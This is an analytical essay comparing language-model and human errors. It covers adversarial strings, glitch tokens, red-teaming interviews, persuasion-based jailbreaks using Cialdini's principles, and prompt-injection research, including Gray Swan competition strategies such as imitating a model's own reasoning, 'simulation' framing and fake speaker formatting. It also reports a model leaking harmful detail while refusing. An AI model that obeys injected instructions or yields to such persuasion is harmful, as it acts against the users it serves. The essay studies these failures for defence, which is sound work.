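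In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested more directly whether a model obeys added text or reacts to a surface pattern. They studied Jev, a typed decision model. This kind of language model gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list and writes no text. They found short strings, mostly ordinary words in an odd order, that could change Jev's correct "yes" to "no" when added to a document. The strings didn't mention the subject of the question, so the correct answer was still "yes".

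If Jev obeyed instructions in documents, plain commands to answer "no" should have worked well. Commands and similar tricks failed in all 10,240 tests. The strings changed Jev's answer on 46% of 264 documents that had played no part in the search. Liu and colleagues then altered the strings:

| Change to the added text | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Negative answer word replaced by its opposite | 3% |
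| One ordinary word deleted | 4% |
| Answer word deleted | 0% |
| Tokens shuffled | 0% |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for a surface pattern, but some of these changes would also stop an instruction from working. Since the correct answer was always "yes", a model that obeyed a string favouring "yes" would have answered correctly. Deleting the answer word would leave the model with no instruction to obey.

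The rest of their evidence is stronger. Jev answered each question twice, once by judging whether a statement was true and once by choosing between "yes" and "no". In five of the nine collections of documents, the strings changed many of the true-or-false answers but none of the 150 choices. A person obeying an instruction to say "no" would presumably have said it both times.

Liu and colleagues also told Jev to treat any instructions in the document as mere content. If the strings worked as instructions, this warning should have weakened them, but the number of wrong answers rose from 122 to 155, apparently because the warning shared some words with the strings. But in the other four collections, the warning reduced wrong answers from 42 to 7, and the strings also changed some of the choices, so obedience may explain part of the effect there.

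When Jev does react to a surface pattern, the pattern resembles the non-robust features of image classifiers, because it affects Jev's answer but wouldn't affect a person's. Jev differs from people here in what it uses as evidence, not just in how it reads the words. But Jev is designed for quick decisions, and a model that can write out its reasoning may behave differently.

### Tokens that the model has hardly seen

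Other failures begin in the tokenizer, a separate program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different, smaller body of text. As Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*, the tokenizer's vocabulary can therefore include tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data.

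The model receives each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than as letters. Training adjusts these numbers to make them useful. In many models, the embedding of a token that never appears in the training text stays close to its starting values or shrinks towards zero. If the token later appears in a prompt, the model has to process numbers that training never connected with any meaning.

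Many of these tokens are left over from the way a tokenizer builds its vocabulary. It joins short tokens into longer ones, and the short ones stay in the vocabulary. For example, "rastructure" is a step on the way to "Infrastructure" but is rarely useful on its own (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*).

The problem is worse when the tokenizer is built from different text than the model is trained on. GPT-J reused the tokenizer from an older model, GPT-2. Land and Bartolo tested its 999 most suspicious tokens and confirmed 200 as under-trained. For GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the same text as the model, they confirmed only 10 of 993. In most of the models they studied, they confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

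Tang and colleagues report that such failures persist in current models. In their example, a model given "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but given "fortawesome", which is a single token, it describes a game about building forts. They tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one test on 12% to 20% of tokens.

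This figure is much higher than Land and Bartolo's because the definition is broader. A model can represent a token's meaning accurately and still miscount its letters, because its input doesn't include them. Similarly, someone who has only heard the name "Worcester" will probably get the number of letters wrong.

Tang and colleagues then gave the models the same text split into different tokens. This fixed an average of 85.1% of the failing tokens without changing the models' weights. They had to search for a good split for each token, because breaking tokens into the pieces that the tokenizer had joined fixed only about 40% in the three models where they tried it. The repair was less complete in practical tasks. When five models had to answer questions about strings containing these tokens, copy them or complete code, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

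These repairs are evidence against premise 2, that the way a system fails reveals how it works. In Chomsky's terms, the models often had the competence, but an unfamiliar token interfered with their performance. A tester who saw only the answer about forts might conclude that the model had no information about the icon library, but adding a space shows that it did.

### Sentences that models and people rank differently

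Bad tokens are an unlikely explanation when every word is common. Golan, who had earlier used controversial stimuli to compare image classifiers, applied the same method to sentences with Siegelman and other colleagues. They looked for pairs of eight-word sentences where one language model gave the first sentence a higher probability and another gave the second a higher probability. Then they asked 100 native English speakers which sentence they would be more likely to hear or read.

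The nine models ranged from a table of how often pairs of words occur together to GPT-2. For a model like GPT-2, the log probability of a whole sentence is the sum

$$\log p(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are its tokens. Higher values, which are closer to zero, mean a likelier sentence.

When Golan and colleagues paired ordinary sentences from Reddit at random, all nine models, including the table of word pairs, predicted people's choices about equally well. On controversial pairs, the models differed widely in accuracy. In one pair, GPT-2 assigned a log probability of −64.92 to "You can reach his stories on an instant" and −40.45 to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope". If these are natural logarithms, GPT-2 rated the antelope sentence about 40 billion times likelier. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about stories.

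The researchers also altered real sentences, changing words so that one model's likelihood rating fell while another's stayed the same or rose. For example, a model called ELECTRA rated "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" at least as likely as the original, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". People generally preferred the real sentences, whichever model had given the altered ones equal or higher ratings.

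All nine models scored below 50% on this test, but the way the sentences were selected makes the models look worse than they are. Each model had already rated the altered sentence at least as highly as the real one, so it could agree with people only when they also preferred the altered sentence. Still, the test shows that all nine models accept some sentences that people find less natural than the originals.

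Of the cases involving text, this one gives the clearest evidence that models have learned something different about language than people have. The sentences are readable and use familiar words, but the models judge them differently than people do. Part of the difference may come from the task, because GPT-2 estimates how likely a string of words is, while people may have been judging whether a sentence was grammatical or made sense.

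The models are also old, and none of them had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Over the whole experiment, GPT-2 matched people best, and the three simplest models matched them worst. Golan and colleagues suggest that better prediction of the next word might close the remaining gap, which would make the difference one of degree. They also consider that models might first have to learn other tasks, such as representing the world and the people in it.

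## What red teamers find when they attack in ordinary language

Most people who attack language models write ordinary sentences rather than nonsense strings. Microsoft's red team carried out more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple hand-written attacks often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's weights, and sometimes better. Hand-written jailbreaks also circulate much more widely on online forums than machine-made strings.

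These lessons come from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the team had practical reasons to prefer simple attacks. Computed attacks take a lot of computing power and often need a model's weights, which most companies don't release. Criminals face the same obstacles. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded an automated detector of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Their makers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

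An attack in plain English that works on a model wouldn't necessarily work on a person. It may succeed for the same reason a lie works on a bank clerk, or because the model makes a mistake a clerk wouldn't, such as following an instruction in a stranger's letter as if it came from the manager.

### What red teamers think they are attacking

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most were men, and only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to take part. After the first interview, the researchers asked people to demonstrate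 an attack as they talked.

The interviewees had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it "prompt engineering" and four called it "red teaming", while others suggested "alchemy" or "spellcasting". They most often talked about the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and a guard to slip past. The next most common metaphor was of an object they could push into a corner. In some rarer metaphors, the model was a being with something like a mind, such as a deity to invoke or a captive to subdue. In others, it was a vehicle, or a cake with morality "baked" into it.

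Inie and colleagues interviewed red teamers and describe an "alchemist mindset" in which they mix things together and see what happens, without knowing why it works. One interviewee, for example, liked to call prompts spells and models demons, as a reminder not to believe their own hype about them. Another wrote prompts as if for a diligent person with perhaps a high-school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions. The interviews are useful evidence of how people find attacks. But if red teamers don't know why an attack works, we can't tell from its success whether the model failed for the same reason a person would.

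Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Several resemble a con artist's methods, such as distracting the target, claiming authority, or starting with a small request and building up to a large one. Others, such as pressing a button to get a different answer to the same question, would not work on a person.

### Tricks that also work on people

The psychologist Robert Cialdini is known for seven principles of persuasion, including deference to authority, liking people who praise us, and commitment, the wish to stay consistent with what we have already agreed to. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested these principles on GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, using them raised the share of objectionable requests the model granted from about 33% to 72%.

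The group then ran a larger experiment, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), on three newer models that reason in writing before they answer. All the requests asked for help with making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times:

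$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

The models complied 35.3% of the time with the control prompts and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive ones. Each of the seven principles raised compliance on all three models. Gradual commitment and appeals to a shared identity had the largest effects, and flattery had one of the smallest. The researchers warn against treating this as a general ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

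Meincke and colleagues describe the models as "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure much as people do, though they aren't people. The researchers don't know exactly why this happens, but they suggest that the models learned it from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours. Later training rewarded the models for being polite and cooperative.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't include any people, so it can't show that people and models respond equally strongly to the same prompts. Some of the effects also have a simpler explanation. In the commitment test, the model had already answered a similar but milder request, and for a system trained to continue text, one helpful answer makes another more likely. A person might comply to avoid seeming inconsistent, but the model's compliance can be explained without that motive.

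The written reasoning sometimes showed that a model had noticed the persuasion, and in one case it described the user as "trying to butter me up". People also become harder to persuade when they notice what someone is doing. Knowledge at Wharton reports that newer models appear harder to persuade than older ones, since persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points in the second study and nearly 40 in the first. But the first study also used an easier request, asking the model to insult the user, which may explain part of the difference.

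False pretexts are another trick that works on people. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to write a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. It did worse when a user kept giving new reasons for wanting a list of supporters with made-up identities. It refused each time, but in doing so it described how someone could put such a list together. People also give things away while refusing to share them, for instance by explaining at length why they can't discuss a colleague's divorce.

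### Failures with no close human parallel

The persuasion experiment also contains evidence of a less human weakness. Compliance with the control prompts, which used no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57% depending on which principle they were matched to, even though they all asked about the same six substances. That range is more than twice as large as the average effect of persuasion. Some control prompts described a more innocent setting than others, so the gap wasn't due to wording alone. Still, people who object to helping strangers make drugs probably wouldn't change their minds so readily when the setting changed.

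Microsoft's red team found a clearer case in a model that accepts both text and pictures. The model usually refused harmful requests that testers typed, but it often complied when they wrote the same kind of request on a picture. A shop assistant who refuses to sell alcohol to a child would also refuse if the child held up a sign asking for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the failure to insufficient safety training. The model could evidently read and understand the request, but its training to refuse did not extend to requests in pictures.

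Greater ability can even make such failures more likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't, so an encoded attack may work only on the larger model. People are similar in that a swindler can't cheat someone with a letter they can't read. But a bilingual person who refuses a request in English will normally refuse it in French too.

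Models also give way to repetition in an unusual way. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a prompt injection attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 tries would have been enough to reach

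$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{20} \approx 98\%$$

Since the success rate was only 78.6% even with 200 attempts allowed, some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Repetition therefore helps most when a model is already unreliable in a particular situation. Unlike a model that starts afresh each time, parents who give in to a child's repeated requests remember the earlier ones. This comparison doesn't show how a person without such memories would respond.

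### The cash drawer and the con artist

Experts disagree about whether prompt injection resembles human deception. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They write that no worker would do it, but that language models comply with this kind of request.

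According to Schneier and Raghavan, people have several defences that models lack. They have instincts about risk, remember who has treated them well or badly, and get training from their employers. They also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and think when something feels wrong. Models also tend to make decisions themselves in cases where an unsure worker could ask the boss.

In the drive-through example, the worker knows that a customer may order a burger but may not give orders about the cash. A model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, so it can treat instructions on a stranger's web page as if they had the user's authority. An attacker sometimes needs only a bare command, not a convincing story.

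But Schneier and Raghavan note that if someone describes the drive-through to a chatbot and asks whether the worker should hand over the money, the chatbot will answer no. This suggests that the model has the relevant knowledge and sometimes fails to use it. That distinction between competence and performance makes it hard to apply premise 2, that the way a system fails reveals how it works. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that the model can't tell whether it is really serving customers or only answering a hypothetical question.

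People can also be tricked into following harmful instructions. Schneier and Raghavan describe a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, pretending to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. He needed a false identity and a long conversation to do this. The managers were wrong about who was calling, but they knew that the instructions came from the caller. A model that obeys a sentence in a web page may have no false belief about who wrote it, because it may never have distinguished the sentence from its user's instructions.

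OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the security industry's term for tricking people into giving away information or access. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called the comparison with online scams misleading.

The comparison is most convincing as advice about defence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits the size of refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails, can have similar limits. For example, ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm before it sends information from a conversation to an outside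 website.

This is sensible whether or not the agent thinks like a person. Agents and people can both need protection from attackers without failing for the same reasons.

### How often attacks succeed now

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public prompt injection competition, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action, and in nearly every scenario the agent's final message also had to hide this from the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

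About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates of 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The overall success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so the attackers neither ran out of working attacks nor found a way to make every attempt succeed. They had unusual advantages, since they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, but they couldn't send a second message to follow up on the first, as a con artist would.

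Gray Swan then built a fixed set of attacks from its competitions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports how newer models did against 1,804 of them. It also gives results for a stronger attacker, a program that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The program had 200 tries at each scenario.

| Model, with written reasoning | Fixed attacks, 1 try | Fixed attacks, 15 tries | Trained attacker, share of tries | Trained attacker, with extra safeguards |
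|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |

After 15 tries, the fixed attacks had succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the others. The models may have had different safeguards, so the comparison isn't exact.

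The figures also depend on the choice of attacks. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries on an earlier version of the test. Opus 5 scored 4.8% on the later version, which included 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. Anthropic also changed the test conditions. The results for the trained attacker show that a low score on old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

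The 56.9% figure is a misleading measure of Fable 5.1. When a safety classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the trained attacker, the product passed on about 64% of the requests. All the successful attacks were on the older model, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier may have flagged the more dangerous attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with requests that were easier to resist.

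Attacks succeeded much less often in web browsing. Without extra safeguards, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of tries, and with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten tries each. None of these tests included human assistants reading the same emails and web pages, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done better. People would probably ignore most of the bare commands, but it's less certain that they would ignore most of the attacks with a believable story.

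### Whether the remaining failures look more human

OpenAI argues that attacks have become more like human deception as models have improved. At first, an attacker could add an instruction to a Wikipedia article, and a model that read the article would often follow it. Models have since become less vulnerable to this, so attackers have added pretexts. OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that worked half the time in testing. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's AI assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside system.

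A busy human assistant might well believe the first part of that email but would probably find the second part strange, because an outsider doesn't normally tell employees what their own tools have permission to do. The attack therefore combined a pretext that might fool a person with a weakness that has more to do with how a model determines whose permission counts.

The competition provides some evidence in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies and compared how often each succeeded. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning was the most successful, working in 4.3% of attempts, followed by telling the model to stop thinking critically (4.1%) and offering rewards or threatening punishments (4.0%). The second and third resemble ways of pressuring a person, but the first has no obvious human counterpart, because someone who reads "I have decided to send the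 money" in a letter doesn't mistake it for their own decision.

The differences between these three rates are too small to say much about which strategy is best. Each attempt used about four strategies on average, and another language model did much of the sorting. Most of the models also had their written reasoning switched off, and imitation reasoning may work differently when a model produces its own. But when the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, the three strategies that worked most often were all specific to machines, imitating things such as software commands or the formatting that separates one speaker's words from another's. Imitation formatting was also one of the most effective strategies against the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more resistant in the competition.

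Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, also tended to work on the others. Gray Swan's collection included 44 of these attacks, and they worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks, which presented the whole situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A bank clerk probably wouldn't hand over money because a customer insisted that the bank was a simulation.

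So the attacks may be getting more human in style without the models failing in more human ways. Bare commands work less often, and attackers need a better story, as they would with a person. But the story often still depends on the model mistaking a stranger's words for its user's instructions or its own reasoning. The trend also partly reflects who is attacking, since people tend to try tricks that work on other people, whereas a program trained to attack keeps whatever succeeds.

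The competition gives only weak evidence that intelligence protects a model from attack, though OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human worker. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a test of difficult science questions tended to have slightly fewer successful attacks against them, but the correlation (−0.31) could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are. If so, developers may be able to remove many of these failures without making the models think any more like people.

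## How the everyday mistakes of language models compare with human mistakes

Everyday mistakes allow a fairer comparison with people than successful attacks do, because nobody picked the questions to catch the model out.

Schneier and Sanders write that people's everyday mistakes cluster where their knowledge is weak and come with some doubt, while a language model's mistakes do neither. For example, they say a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Their essay gives no figures for either difference.

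How mistakes cluster matters even when overall scores are the same. Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 questions, ten on each of ten topics, and each gets 20 wrong. The person gets everything wrong on two topics, while the model gets two questions wrong on every topic. After one wrong answer about chemistry, the person is certain to get the other nine chemistry questions wrong, but the model has a one in nine chance of getting any given one of them wrong. A short test would reveal the person's weak topics, but someone relying on the model would have to check all its answers.

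### Defining a haiku without recognising one

Exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so an examiner needs only a few questions to find the mistake.

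Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that gives 1 to the texts it accepts and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, right or wrong. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions that people can answer perfectly only if they understand the concept:

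$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Suppose a haiku is any poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and people misunderstand this rule in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any poem with three lines. An imaginary model follows the correct rule, except that it rejects poems that mention Tuesday.

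| Poem | Correct answer | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about a frog | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5, about a frog | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5-7-5, mentions Tuesday | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because everyone who misunderstands haikus will accept it. The model correctly rejects it and so passes the exam, but then gets the Tuesday poem wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a mistake a potemkin, after the sham villages that Goodfellow and colleagues also alluded to in describing image classifiers.

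An exam written for people is valid for language models when the interpretations that models might hold are the same as those people might hold. Strictly, it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. Examiners could also write questions aimed at the models' own misunderstandings, but they would have to find out what those are.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by treating a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing new ones that met certain constraints, and editing existing ones so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

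| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Classifying is a yes-or-no task, so random guessing would get half the answers wrong. The researchers doubled the error rate for this task so that 1 would mean "no better than guessing". A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret. But the post halves all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only the classifying rate.

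The post's more serious criticism is that the study has no human comparison. Psychologists and economics students helped to write or label the examples, but nobody had to define the concepts and then do the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. Some of the mistakes do look strange. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

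Other tasks would be hard for many people. In one, the model had to write a passage that showed two psychological biases and avoided a third. In another, it had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post was showing a particular bias. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a psychologist outvoted by the other two would have got it wrong. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, as the forum post points out. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by requiring a model to classify some examples correctly, as well as give a definition, before they credit it with understanding. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on further questions.

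The researchers also checked whether models were consistent. A model wrote something that was or wasn't an example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. But when models wrote their own questions, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini's grades were wrong by its own standards about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Written reasoning evidently helps with some kinds of inconsistency but not others.

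All these models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study that tests newer models or includes people.

### Thirteen tests from the psychology laboratory

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned 13 psychological tests into text, gave them to 54 models whose weights anyone can download, and compared their answers with published human results. The models often showed the same effects as people but made different errors.

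In the 2-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the task is to spot any letter that matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which repeat a recent letter at the wrong distance. Both people and models reported more false matches for lures than for ordinary letters. But models also reported matches for 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people, even though the models could still read the earlier letters.

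The Stroop test requires people to name the colour of a printed word while ignoring what the word says, such as "red" printed in blue. The text version gave the colour in a written label instead of ink. When the word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. Both were susceptible to Stroop interference, but models' accuracy fell by about seven times as many percentage points.

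Models were better than people at repeating nine digits in order (75.0% against 32.7%) but worse at reversing three digits (61.1% against 96.1%). This is a double dissociation, so the models can't simply have less of a single ability than people. The digits stayed visible to the models, while people had to remember them. That explains the models' advantage in repeating digits, but it should have made reversing them easier too.

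Some of the other differences between people and models came mainly from models that couldn't do the task. People who study a list such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. Hou and colleagues measured how much more often people and models accepted related words like this than unrelated ones. The average difference between people and models was 29 percentage points. It fell to 6 points, too small to be reliable, among the 21 models that could tell the studied words from the others.

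Model size also mattered on some tests. In the Stroop test, conflict increased models' errors by 32 percentage points more than it increased people's, but this gap was only about 4 points for the nine largest models that answered directly. The same nine models still reported far too many matches in the 2-back test, and across the 13 tests, larger models were not consistently closer to people. These results give some support to premise 4, that the difference is one of kind, because increasing model size did not reliably remove it.

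Written reasoning might help more. Only three of the 54 models reasoned before answering, and they were the only ones to reach 80% accuracy on the 2-back test when matches and non-matches counted equally. Hou and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, such as GPT and Claude. No people took the text versions, so some of the differences between models and people may come from the change of format.

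### Confidence in wrong answers

One of the 13 tests bears directly on the claim that models make mistakes without doubt. People and models answered general-knowledge questions, each with two options, and rated their confidence. If $c_{\text{right}}$ is the confidence attached to a randomly chosen right answer and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ the confidence attached to a randomly chosen wrong one, the measure is

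$$P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A score of 1 means every right answer came with more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the confidence ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.714 and models 0.573. The models were also more confident on average than people (85.9% against 79.3%) despite giving fewer right answers. These results are close to Schneier and Sanders's claim that models are just as confident when wrong, though the claim exaggerates a little.

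Hou and colleagues then looked at the probabilities the models gave the two options when answering. In the 41 models where they could measure this well, the probabilities scored 0.763, slightly higher than people's stated confidence. The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it wasn't reflected in their ratings. A person might similarly hesitate over an answer and then claim to be 90% sure.

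Models did even worse when they had to bet on their answers. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including one that got 86.7% of the answers right and always bet low. The researchers later labelled the bets A and B and swapped which letter meant the larger amount. Most models tended to choose the same letter whichever amount it stood for, so their bets reflected a preference for a label more than confidence in their answers.

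GPT-5, a newer model, also could not reliably predict which tasks it would fail, according to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*. Different models' estimates of a question's difficulty agreed more with one another than with data on how hard people found the question.

### Sentences and arguments that mislead both

Model errors are less random than the remark about cabbages and goats suggests. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 models the same sentences and questions. One sentence was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" Readers tend to think the man hunted the deer until they reach "ran". Linguists call sentences that mislead readers this way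 garden-path sentences. The study used four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat".

People averaged 28.3% across the seven structures, and no more than 41.7% on any of them. Most of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would usually have scored higher. But the conditions were hard, because each word appeared for only 0.4 seconds, people couldn't look back, and answers that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. When other volunteers read the clearer sentence "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", only 19.1% gave the expected answer that the man did not hunt the deer, though it seems reasonable to suppose that he did.

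At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 46.8% on the garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the others. With more reasoning, its scores on the four kinds of garden-path sentence rose by 29 to 55 percentage points. A model can make some of the same mistakes as people and then avoid them when it reasons more. People might also do better if they could reread the sentences, but this experiment didn't let them.

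Models and people also tended to agree about which structures were harder. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two rankings for structure $i$, the rank correlation for seven structures is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{7(7^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The highest for any model was 0.929, for o4-mini. Swapping two pairs of neighbouring structures in an otherwise identical ranking would give this figure. Among the open-weight models, larger ones generally had higher correlations.

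Amouyal and colleagues also compared each difficult sentence with an easier version. Weak models often did badly on both and strong models did well on both, so the human pattern appeared mainly in models of intermediate strength. The resemblance on any given sentence structure may therefore disappear as models improve. Similar average scores also don't show whether people and models failed on the same sentences, which error consistency does measure.

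There is some evidence of agreement on individual items from logic problems. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models newly written arguments, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. An example of the type is:

1. All students read.
2. Some people who read are professors.
3. Therefore some students are professors.

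The conclusion doesn't follow, and most people notice. If the second line is about people who write essays and the conclusion is that some students write essays, many more people accept the argument, although its logic is the same. The models showed the same bias, and they also tended to get the same individual arguments wrong as people did.

People and language models also both did better on a well-known card puzzle when it involved a realistic rule. In the abstract version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, people should turn over D and 7, but many choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The models tested were old, such as GPT-3.5, and newer ones may make too few mistakes on such problems for a comparison.

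An irrelevant detail can affect a model's judgments differently from people's, even where the two otherwise closely match. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded after seeing a picture. The picture had little effect on people's ratings but pushed the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. Text placed before the sentence pushes people's ratings in a similar way. Lappin suggests that people can ignore the picture while they judge the sentence, whereas it affects how models process the sentence.

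### How training changes the resemblance

Much of the resemblance may come from pretraining, because models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with transcripts of psychology experiments covering about 208,000 people and 26 million responses. They gave a model each transcript and measured the probability $p$ it assigned to what the person did next. The score for each response is $-\log p$, so a lower score means a better prediction. For example, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39.

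Pretrained models nearly always predicted people better than the assistants made from them did. The gap was largest on tests of reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that models learn some human biases in pretraining and lose them when they are later trained to give correct answers. Across four generations of the Qwen models, the average gap grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. These differences are small, but newer training methods seem to be moving assistants further from people even as the pretrained models improve.

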